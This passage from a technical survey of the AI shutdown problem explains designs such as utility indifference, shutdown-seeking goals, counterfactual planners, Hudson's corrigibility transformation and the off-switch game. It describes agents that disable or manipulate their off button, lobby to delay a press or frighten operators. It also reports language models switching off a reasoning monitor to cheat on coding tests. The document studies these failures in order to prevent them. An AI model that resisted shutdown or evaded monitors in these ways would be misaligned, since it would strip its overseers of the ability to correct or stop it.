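The incentive can also make the agent interfere with a button press. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads, an unpressed button means tails, so the agent scores its prospects at 0 and wants to remove the arm. An operator who tends to shut the agent down after what it considers very good news has the same effect, so the agent would gain by changing the operator's habits. Finally, an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody else presses the button. These incentives violate the second and third of the five requirements.

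A careful operator already presses the button when a plan is going wrong, so the problem arises even if the agent builds nothing. Suppose a safe plan is worth 10 for certain, and a reckless plan is worth 30 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. On average the reckless plan is worth 3. But if the operator catches every failure, the button stays unpressed only when the plan succeeds, so the indifferent agent scores the reckless plan at 30. The more reliably the operator catches failures, the higher the agent scores reckless plans.

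Soares and colleagues think this failure may be fixable by having the agent predict what would happen if the button were set to unpressed from outside, instead of what is likely given that it is unpressed.

### A blocked signal instead of an unpressed button

Armstrong's own version avoids the coin problem. It changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs alone. It developed from suggestions that designers could make an AI believe that nobody would ever press its button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, rejects this because "nobody ever presses the button" is hard to define and because giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that the system might work out that people had altered its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer not to be shut down, it might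 change them back.

In this design, pressing the button sends a signal along a wire. A random event on the wire then either lets the signal through, which happens almost every time, or blocks it. Each possible world in which the signal gets through has a twin that is the same except that the random event blocks the signal. The designer gives the first world the utility of its twin:

U′(signal gets through) = U(same world, signal blocked)

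The agent is then indifferent to whether the signal gets through. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, even though that will almost certainly shut it down. If the designer instead gave the blocked world the utility of the world where the signal gets through, the agent would behave as though shutdown always worked.

In the coin example, if the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the signal is blocked in the twin world but the coin has still landed tails, so that world is worth 0. Building the arm therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and any effort spent on it would be wasted. The comparison holds the coin fixed and changes only the event on the wire, which the agent can't connect with the news.

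Armstrong extends the method from shutdown to any change of goal. When an agent with utility function u gets a signal to adopt v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | change goes through) + E(u | change blocked)

plus any constants left from earlier changes. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging it.

Soares and colleagues write that this version also solves the problem of successors, but Armstrong lists the problem as one that a small tweak might resolve, which implies that the published version still has it. The formula supports Armstrong's reading, because the subtracted term cancels anything the agent does to v before the change. One of Armstrong's lemmas states that the agent is indifferent to such actions. Even if v penalises machinery that ignores the button, the agent will still build it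 to save 0.1. Armstrong also says that the agent may dismantle the shutdown apparatus if it needs the materials.

The agent also takes bad bets, because it plans for the case where the signal is blocked, which almost never happens after a press. It will accept a bet that pays 1 if the wire blocks the signal and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through, because it scores the second case as though it were the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a simpler example of this effect, in which an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. For the same reason, an agent that expects to change goals will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong accepts this as a drawback of indifference, although a designer who installed a button to correct the agent's goals might not.

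### An implicit score of zero

A designer can also set the score for being off without meaning to. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Roughly, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable agent would do.

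Some of those programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can separate them from the rest. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

L = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability that environment ν gives the agent the observation and reward e after history h and action a. Dying means that the agent sees and does nothing more. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises total reward treats dying exactly like entering a state that gives reward 0 forever. Designers don't have to program this 0 into the agent, because it follows from the rewards stopping.

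Adding a constant to every reward can then change what the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where this effect is easy to calculate. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. The first row below gives Wyeth and Hutter's values, and each of the other rows adds a different constant to every reward.

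| Added to every reward | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | −2 | −1/3 |

Adding a constant normally makes no difference, because every future gains or loses the same amount. Here, a future that ends early incurs only part of the deduction. Once the deduction exceeds 0.5, the agent prefers the risky action.

Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for AIμ, a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action is worth more than 0, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. In the running example, changing the sign of the rewards moves V up or down while s stays at 0. A designer can keep the sign of the rewards from accidentally deciding whether the agent prefers shutdown by including an explicit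 off state and choosing its reward.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never observe its own death, so each dangerous step it survives makes it more confident that the world is safe. If it really has a 10% chance of dying at each step and survives 20 steps, the odds it gives to there being no danger, relative to the true risk, rise by a factor of about 8. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is following falls to zero, whatever the true chance is. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has no evidence that the action is safe.

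### How much of this applies to real agents

Any planner, not just AIXI, implicitly scores being off at 0 if it adds up rewards until it is switched off and counts nothing afterwards. If someone adds a small penalty per step to make the planner work faster, its designer should expect it to respond differently to the off button.

Interpreting missing probability as death is less secure, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two coincide. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next. They consider an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the agent behaves as it would if it expected to die. When rewards can be negative, the worst continuation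 is as bad as anything the agent could experience, so the agent has no reason to seek it out. In the example above, the risky plan is worth 4/3 and the safe plan 1 on this interpretation. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the difference at 1/3, so it no longer switches the agent from self-preservation to suicide.

AIXI also assumes that it acts on its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game who doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI can represent a power cut as the end of its observations, but it can't represent an operator editing its program. So the results about death don't show whether it would accept a correction to its goals.

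They also don't cover an agent that builds or meets others like itself. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees don't apply in such a world if they assume the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses.

Several variants of AIXI are attempts to treat the agent as part of its world. Reflective AIXI uses a special oracle that lets it reason about environments as complex as itself, but it still has unlimited computing power. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of actions, its predictions never become reliable, even in an environment that only repeats each action back to it. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic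 environment, but also removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. At least for the rescaled variant, a designer would have to represent shutdown explicitly and choose a score for it.

### Making shutdown the goal

Martin and colleagues suggest that a suicidal agent could act as its own safety device, since it would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way. They call the proposal tentative, because such an agent would be dangerous unless it had a safe way to destroy itself. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson develop the idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and putting obstacles to that goal in place that people remove once the AI has done useful work.

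The obstacles should be ones that only a dangerous ability would overcome. If people are worried about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. If they are worried about the AI getting online, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. An AI that gains either ability then uses it to switch itself off.

In the running example, let s be 100 and let k be the points the agent loses by reaching its button. Leaving the button alone scores 8 + 20 = 28 and pressing it scores 100 − k, so the agent works as long as k is above 72. If the agent learns to open the safe, k falls below 72 and the agent shuts down, so the designer is using the upper limit of the safe range as a tripwire.

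Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is also easier to specify than most goals. A developer can reward an agent in training whenever it presses the button, whereas utility indifference needs a precisely calibrated correction. They add that the goal doesn't lead to endless precautions, because the agent can't act once it has shut down. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips, by contrast, may make a million and still keep going because it sees a small chance that it has failed.

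The reward has to be for the right thing, though. An agent that learns to value pressing the button might disconnect it so that it can keep pressing it. An agent that values only being off might choose a destructive way to get switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests combining the two into a goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

Soares and colleagues' main objection is that such an agent might do harm to make people switch it off. With s at 100, each percentage point added to the chance of a press is worth 0.9 to the agent. If it can't open the safe but can frighten the operator into pressing the button, at a cost of 1, doing so scores 99 and working scores 28. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this could make the agent either dangerous or, if people keep switching it off, useless. They offer several replies:

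- The failure is a safe one. If an AI meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get switched off, people can switch it off, change its environment and try again.
- People can make misbehaviour a poor route to shutdown. They could respond by cutting the AI's computing power until it is almost off but can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up its shutdown.
- Developers can use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods, and then deploy agents with other goals. The deployed agents wouldn't manipulate people into switching them off, but they wouldn't have the tripwire either.

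The first reply works well for disturbing pictures, but much less well for an agent whose first attempt could do serious damage. The second is hard to make credible. To remove the incentive, people would have to refuse a full shutdown to an agent that has just done harm, when they will most want to switch it off. If they give in later, a patient agent still gets the shutdown it wanted. Goldstein and Robinson note that if an AI tried to disempower humanity, people could always let it shut down at once. That would end the danger, but the agent's threat would have worked. The third reply avoids the objection for deployed agents by no longer applying the proposal to them.

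Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to worry, as people do, that a new AI might turn out badly, and so to build a successor that also seeks shutdown. But an agent that is about to be off for good has little reason to care what its successor does afterwards. Conitzer worries that the agent might even build other powerful systems to make sure that its shutdown has worked. The agent also isn't corrigible in the wider sense, because it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

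Conitzer makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and a useful task its secondary one. The agent runs inside two sandboxes, which are enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. The agent should be able to use any dangerous ability to get out of the inner sandbox quickly. For manipulation, the way out could be a set of puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as they are easier than manipulating the people the agent talks to. An agent that could frighten its operator could then reach the button more easily by solving the puzzles. This answers the objection better than a slow shutdown does, but it works only for dangers the designers anticipated.

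The agent might also waste time trying to escape, though Conitzer thinks a good decision-maker would soon give up and get on with the task. It would be more serious if people came to depend on the agent for years before it found a way out. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

Conitzer proves that nobody will ever build a dangerous AI this way if four assumptions hold. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must immediately escape and press the button. The developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer describes these assumptions as strong. The last depends most on developers' restraint, because after an AI switches itself off, they can strengthen the inner sandbox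 and start it again.

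## Planning as if the button were beyond the agent's influence

The designs in the last section change the score an agent receives for being off. A designer can instead keep the scoring rule the same and change what the planner assumes about the button. The planner scores each action in a simulated world where the button stays unpressed no matter what anyone does. It then takes the highest-scoring action in the real world, where the operator can still press the button.

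In the running example, every simulated run now reaches the end:

- Leave the button alone: 10
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9
- Press the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation, so tampering with the button has a cost and no benefit. An agent that simulates itself staying in charge gets the same scores, but if a press cuts the power to its motors, it foresees the power cut and has a reason to prevent the press. An agent that simulates nobody pressing the button has no such reason, because the power stays on in its simulation.

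### Setting the button or conditioning on it

An agent can assume an unpressed button in two ways, and they lead to different behaviour. Conditioning asks what is likely given that the button is unpressed. Intervening, written do(unpressed), asks what would follow if something outside the world set the button to unpressed. Let x be any fact that is settled before the press, such as whether a plan has worked. Then

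p(x | unpressed) = p(x) · p(unpressed | x) / p(unpressed)

p(x | do(unpressed)) = p(x)

Under the first formula, an agent can make its prospects look better by arranging for the button to be pressed when the news is bad, which is why the agent in the coin-toss example built an arm to press its own button. The agent can't do this under the second formula, because it treats the button as unaffected by anything that would normally influence it.

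The reckless plan from the last section scored 30 for an agent that conditions. An agent that intervenes learns nothing about the plan from the button, so it scores the plan at its true average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 and prefers the safe plan worth 10.

Conditioning also fails when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, because the first formula then divides by the probability of an unpressed button, which is 0. Intervening still gives an answer because it doesn't require that probability to be above 0.

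### Two subagents with a veto each

An agent that plans only under do(unpressed) has no reason to build machines that obey the button, since its plans assume the button is never pressed. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to fix this by putting two subagents inside one AI. The working subagent pursues the normal goals U_N and plans under do(unpressed). The shutdown subagent pursues U_S and plans under do(pressed). The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

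Consider again the machinery that is slightly cheaper to build if it ignores the button. The scores for the default are chosen for illustration.

| Action | Working subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Default: build nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Build machinery that obeys the button | 9.9 | 1 |
| Build machinery that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes the last option, and both subagents prefer the obedient machinery to the default. Unlike the indifferent agent, the shutdown subagent gets no compensation for the −1,000.

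The subagents also have to settle who is in charge once the button's state is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to bet all their influence on that state. The working subagent promises to obey the shutdown subagent if the button turns out to be pressed, and the shutdown subagent promises to obey the working subagent if it doesn't. Each is certain it will win the bet, so each expects to give up nothing.

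One commenter on the proposal suspected that the subagents could still agree to manipulate the button. Suppose it is equally likely that somebody presses the button, that nobody does, or that the AI gets to decide. The first two scenarios are worth 0 to both subagents, and the third is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the subagents condition on the button, both do better when the AI leaves it unpressed in the third scenario. The working subagent's expected value rises from 0 to 3 because that scenario now counts among the unpressed ones, and the shutdown subagent's rises from −3 to 0 because it no longer counts among the pressed ones. If they intervene on the button instead, each averages over all three scenarios, so their expected values are 2 and −2 whatever the AI does with the button. The commenter agreed that the objection had assumed conditioning.

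Another difficulty is harder to remove: the veto protects the shutdown behaviour of new machines but not the button itself. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button gets pressed, even if someone has taken it away, so it has no reason to veto its removal. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, since they have bet everything on it, but neither has a reason to keep it within a person's reach, so a button locked in a vault would suit them both.

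The choice of default also matters, because if the default is to do nothing, a shutdown subagent that prefers inactivity will veto everything else. U_S therefore has to rank some useful action above doing nothing. Another commenter asked about an investment that loses 1 point now and gains 10 at every later step. A shutdown subagent that scored points the same way would count only the loss, because it is certain that shutdown will come before the gains. The reply was that the two subagents have different utility functions, so the loss need not matter to the shutdown subagent. That is true, but the designer still has to find a U_S that permits ordinary investments and forbids disobedient machines.

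Wentworth and Lorell would like the working subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the AI does useful work. But a veto lets the shutdown subagent threaten to block everything unless it gets a larger share. Each subagent would also gain by getting rid of the other before the button is pressed. And if the button can be pressed at many times, the design needs a subagent for each time. With 100 subagents that each have an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, the chance of at least one veto is 63%. Subagents for neighbouring times would want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would be less independent and the problem smaller.

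### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) instead keeps one agent and tests it in simulation. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. An electric car always earns 1 point. A petrol car earns 2 points until the people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points afterwards. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of the sixth step. The agent plans perfectly because its world model is a copy of the simulated world.

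The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, for each step it spends lobbying. Delaying the button press by one step lets it build ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones, a gain of 10 points before discounting. The lobbying power in the table is the number of steps one lobbying action can move the press.

| Lobbying power | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lobbies once and delays the press by a step | Never lobbies; press after step 6 |
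| 0.5 | Lobbies at every step before the press except the last | Never lobbies; press after step 6 |
| 5 | Lobbies every fifth step, and the press never comes | Never lobbies; press after step 6 |

The correction is a payment that the agent receives at the moment of the press:

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

V(R_N) is what the agent would earn from then on if it kept its old reward function, and V(R_S) is what it would earn with the new one. Holtman's correction is a form of utility indifference. It starts from the world just after the press and puts a different reward function into the simulated agent, so it doesn't require conditioning. Soares and colleagues instead start before the press and condition on the state of the button. When Holtman simulated an agent of that kind, it predicted the press with certainty, which left their correction undefined. Setting the undefined values to zero produced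 an agent that lobbied.

The two corrections also made the agents gamble differently. At one step, the agent could take a bet that paid either 20 cars or none, and that came with a free mechanical arm that would press the button if the agent lost. The agent that conditioned took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent took it only if the odds were at least even. It still accepted the arm in those cases, so Holtman recommends making such arms expensive to build.

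Holtman proves that, under some conditions, the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent that will have its old reward function forever, until the button is pressed. Its world model can still predict the exact time step of the press, but the compensating reward makes that prediction irrelevant to its choices.

One condition is that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function is stored in the agent's computer. Holtman discovered why this is needed when trying to write the proof without it. The agent can build a device that reads the stored reward function and slows down electric car production if it finds R_S. The device goes off only in the simulation that calculates V(R_S), where the computer holds R_S, because the real computer holds the combined function. This lowers V(R_S), which is subtracted in the correction, so the agent receives a larger correction when the button is pressed.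 The agent therefore builds the device and then lobbies for an early press to receive the correction sooner. A revised correction, which keeps the combined function in the simulated computer too, removes this incentive.

### What the corrected agent neglects

An agent that plans as if its goal will never change doesn't protect things it will need only after the change. In one run, the machinery for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car's worth of production at step 3. The corrected agent didn't make this sacrifice, so after the button was pressed it built electric cars for three steps and then built nothing. It was also indifferent between adding a second petrol line that would obey a stop signal and one that wouldn't.

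Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the agent could earn less than 5 points under R_S, its post-press reward function. With this penalty, the agent protected the electric machinery and built the line that could stop. In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, one participant argued that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown, because the correction cancels everything to do with R_S. Another replied that the version with the penalty does not. Each is right about a different version, but the penalty sets only a minimum. Suppose an unstoppable line built two petrol cars a step. After the press, it would lose 4 points a step while the agent earned 10 from electric cars, leaving 6, which is above the threshold of 5. The agent would then build this line if it were even slightly cheaper than the one that could stop. The penalty also doesn't cover an unstoppable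 machine that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a richer simulation in which some of the lobbying returned. In it, people notice when an agent ignores an update. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and destroy the equipment that makes the cars. The corrected agent obeys updates, so the attack never actually happens. But the agent calculates its payment by simulating a future in which it keeps its old goal, and that future includes the attack. Delaying the real update delays the simulated attack, so the agent lobbied at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8. It did not lobby at 0.3 and below, or at 1 and above. Any agent that plans by simulating a button with no effect may also have to simulate how people react when the button stops working.

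### A planning world with no stop mode

In later work, Holtman dropped the payment and edited the simulation directly. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes the learning world, where the agent really acts, from a planning world, which exists only in its computer. The stop-button agent works as follows:

1. Machine learning produces a function L that predicts how the agent's surroundings respond to its commands.
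2. The agent builds a planning world from L, its reward function and the present state. This world has no stop mode, so a press there has no effect on what the agent can do next.
3. The agent finds the best action in the planning world.
4. It takes that action in the real world, unless the real stop mode is on, in which case it does nothing at every later step.

The agent also enters stop mode when a time limit passes or when the reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a set limit. The reward limit is meant to stop an agent if its power suddenly grows, before its overseers lose control of it.

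The same method covers changes of goal. Suppose an agent reads its reward function from a terminal and can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that awards an astronomical number of points. A planner with an accurate simulation takes over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman changes the planning world so that the current reward function scores every later step. Typing in the new function then earns no points, so the agent makes paperclips. This agent behaves exactly like the one given extra reward, but the reason for its behavior is much easier to see.

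The protection covers only the part of shutdown that takes place in the agent's computer. If a press also cut the power to a robot's motors, L could learn to predict the power cut, and leaving the button alone would again score 8 in the running example. Holtman also points out an indirect incentive to block people's access to the button. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening people into making them. If L predicts people well, threats will work better in the planning world once the agent has blocked that access, because the people there don't know that the button does nothing.

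### Refusing an update without refusing it

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the agent a real option to refuse shutdown, instead of having it assume that it can't influence the button. With each action, the agent chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through designated channels, and a shutdown counts as an update. Because it can refuse without penalty, an agent with an ordinary goal would never give anything up to disable its button.

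The next step is to stop it refusing. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total reward that the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and refuses updates. The transformed goal gives the agent

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them

where δ is any positive bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which arrives after it has chosen an action and before it carries the action out. With a bonus of 1, the running example looks like this:

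| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 8 | 11 |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. It gets a bonus for being willing to accept a press, not for an actual press, so it has no reason to cause one.

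Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive every designated update. The transformation produces a corrigible goal from any original goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. If the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal, then until the first update request the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that simply pursued it. No other corrigible goal does better while the agent's goal stays in place. Tampering must lose the agent at least a little value, though, because otherwise the agent could rate blocking updates as highly as leaving them alone.

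To cover successors, Hudson penalizes the agent for creating other agents that lack the same property, and lets it refuse updates to its successors as well as to itself. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but a designer who had that list would already have solved much of the fourth requirement.

Hudson tested the transformation in an extended version of the off-switch gridworld. One tile sent a shutdown signal through a designated channel and another through an undesignated one, each with probability 0.9. The agent could disable either tile but was supposed to disable only the undesignated one. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal came. A standard agent refused the signal in 78% of runs. An agent that could not refuse disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs, as one would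 expect from forced obedience.

In a second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to their goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, the standard agent 5%, and an agent given a large reward for being updated 96%. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted 95% and the agent rewarded for being updated 74%.

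The test on language models is weaker evidence. Hudson gave three models 64 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it caught them, but they could switch it off. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, they switched it off 73% of the time. When given the transformed goal, they switched it off 1% of the time and cheated just as often. However, the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop shows that the models could follow this unusual instruction, but it is little evidence of whether they would have the same priorities without it.

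### Bad bets and wasted investments

All three approaches lead an agent to take bad bets, as Armstrong's version of indifference did. For example, a contract might give the agent in the running example 1 point if it finishes its task and take away 10 points if it doesn't. The contract's expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, but an agent that plans as if it will finish values it at +1 and signs.

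Wentworth and Lorell's working subagent also wrongly treats the button as independent of the person pressing it, so it will bet that the operator can push the button without it being pressed. Another agent that knows better could win money from such bets. One suggested remedy is to add a third subagent that trades on the AI's internal bets using the accurate world model and has no preferences about what the AI does. Nobody has shown whether this would give the AI a reason to influence the button again. Holtman's corrected agent and Hudson's transformed one can predict the press correctly, and misjudge only what depends on whether they keep operating afterwards.

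Some critics think any such error rules out the approach, since Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that loses no competence by being corrigible. Defenders reply that the agent can plan with the false assumption without believing it. It can keep an accurate world model and apply do() only when it compares actions, as causal decision theory does with an agent's own choices. This should keep the error from spreading to the agent's beliefs, but the contract is still just as bad.

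An agent that plans this way can lose a lot just before a shutdown. In one of Holtman's runs, the agent stopped production at step 6 to double its capacity for petrol cars. The button was pressed at the end of that step, so the agent lost ten cars' worth of production and never used the new equipment. An agent that took the press into account would have expanded only if it could make up the lost production before the press. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to an agency that keeps awarding solar subsidies under the old rules until the day new ones take effect, even though its staff know the old rules have failed. The comparison also shows the benefit, because such an agency spends nothing on lobbying against the change.

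Hudson's guarantee of equal performance doesn't remove this problem, because it compares performance only up to the first update request. The transformed agent values work that would have been useful only after the request just as highly as Holtman's agent did. How much this matters depends on how often people use the button. An agent would waste little work if the button were an emergency stop pressed once in a thousand runs, but a good deal if people used it to change the agent's goals every week.

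### Finding the button in the world model

To plan under do(unpressed), an agent needs something in its world model that corresponds to the button. Wentworth and Lorell list this as an open problem. The two subagents have to agree with each other and with the operator on what counts as a press, and that shared meaning has to stay the same as the subagents learn more about the world. If the model represents the plastic button but the operator actually stops the agent by pulling out a cable, the assumption removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the button but not with the cable.

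Holtman avoids part of the problem by applying the assumption to a signal at the edge of the agent's computer, where the designer knows exactly what the signal is. The physical terminal remains an ordinary object in the world model, so the agent might take it apart for scrap. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a more robust design, in which a control centre keeps sending cryptographically signed permission to continue and the agent stops when the messages stop. An agent that broke up its receiver for parts would shut itself down, and it would have to forge or steal the key to keep running without permission.

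In Hudson's design, accepting or refusing an update is part of the agent's action, so the designer has to specify the update channels but doesn't have to locate them inside a learned model. Hudson also notes that the design works for an agent that knows it exists, whereas Holtman has to keep the agent's machinery out of what the agent models.

### Does coherence rule this out?

Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning. In his view, a system that is very good at planning will tend towards coherence, meaning roughly that its beliefs and choices fit together like those of a single utility maximiser, and a coherent system protects itself. In an online exchange with Holtman, he raised two objections to designs like these. First, an agent that plans as if a press had probability 0 has no use for its button and will tend to design it out. Second, a false assumption that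 developers train into a weak system may not last as the system becomes more capable. For example, a machine taught that 2 + 2 = 5 might start to act as if the answer were 4 once it was much more intelligent.

Holtman agreed that corrigibility conflicts with coherence as usually understood, and proposed giving up a little coherence. The planner keeps an accurate model of its surroundings and is wrong only about its own stop mechanism, which is a much smaller error than getting arithmetic wrong. Holtman also argued that coherence depends on the reward function used to judge it. The agent perfectly maximises a function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does exactly what its design prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

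That construction would make any behaviour coherent. It shows that coherence alone can't rule out corrigibility, but it gives no reason to expect a corrigible design to survive training. Yudkowsky's first objection is correct wherever removing the button brings a small benefit, and a design needs measures such as the signed messages to address it.

The second objection depends on where the assumption is stored. In Holtman's planner, a programmer leaves the stop mode out of the planning world, and learning changes only L. Further learning therefore makes L more accurate without adding the stop mode back. The agent could in principle learn a model of its own machinery, but the design doesn't use one. A single network trained end to end doesn't separate its world model from its planning in this way. It could learn the assumption only from its training, and further training might remove it.

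Hudson's transformation fits current methods best, because many reinforcement learning systems already include a critic, a network component that predicts future reward. The critic would have to predict future reward when the agent refuses updates, but training teaches the agent to accept them, so examples of refusal become rare. Hudson suggests letting an "accept" decision take effect only with some probability, which decreases during training. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same result, so those steps can train the critic's predictions for both choices. The gridworld agents were small networks trained directly on the transformed goal. Hudson leaves training a language model this way to future work.

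## When the agent is unsure what it should value

The agents described so far have a fully specified goal, and their designers have to keep that goal from leading them to interfere with the shutdown button. Another approach gives the agent a reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is trying to do whatever its operator values but is uncertain what that is. The operator's decision about whether to press the button is then evidence of what the operator values, which the agent can use to choose its actions.

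### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this idea in a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
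- It can propose the action and wait. The result is worth U if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if the human switches it off.

The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a payoff but the robot doesn't fully know what that payoff depends on. The off-switch game comes from the original version of this framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a later variant in which preferences leave some options unranked.

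Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human never makes a mistake.

- Act: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot waits, and it would give up as much as 4 points to keep the button working. In general, it would disable the button only if p(V − W) > c. Here, carrying on is worth −20 when the human would press, so the left side is 0.2 × (−20) = −4, and the robot wouldn't disable the button even if doing so were free.

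The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise, which gives

Δ = min( Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. In the example the terms are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. The robot also has no reason to press its own button, since that would give up the 8 points it expects from waiting.

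This theorem assumes that the robot shares the human's goals, and that the human chooses rationally and knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. It also assumes that asking has no downside. If asking took up 5 points' worth of the human's time, the robot in the example would act without asking.

The human's decision must also depend on U. If the human pressed the button one time in five for no reason, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the robot would bypass them. A person's press matters to the robot because the decision carries information about U, which a lightning strike that cuts its power would not. Thorstad uses the same point to argue that a shutdown request can change what an agent prefers.

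A designer who makes the robot as unsure as possible gets more deference but a less useful robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where it receives a noisy clue about U. The human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the quality of the clue. When the robot was less certain than that, it had a stronger incentive to wait, but its usefulness fell, and fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

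### Humans who make mistakes

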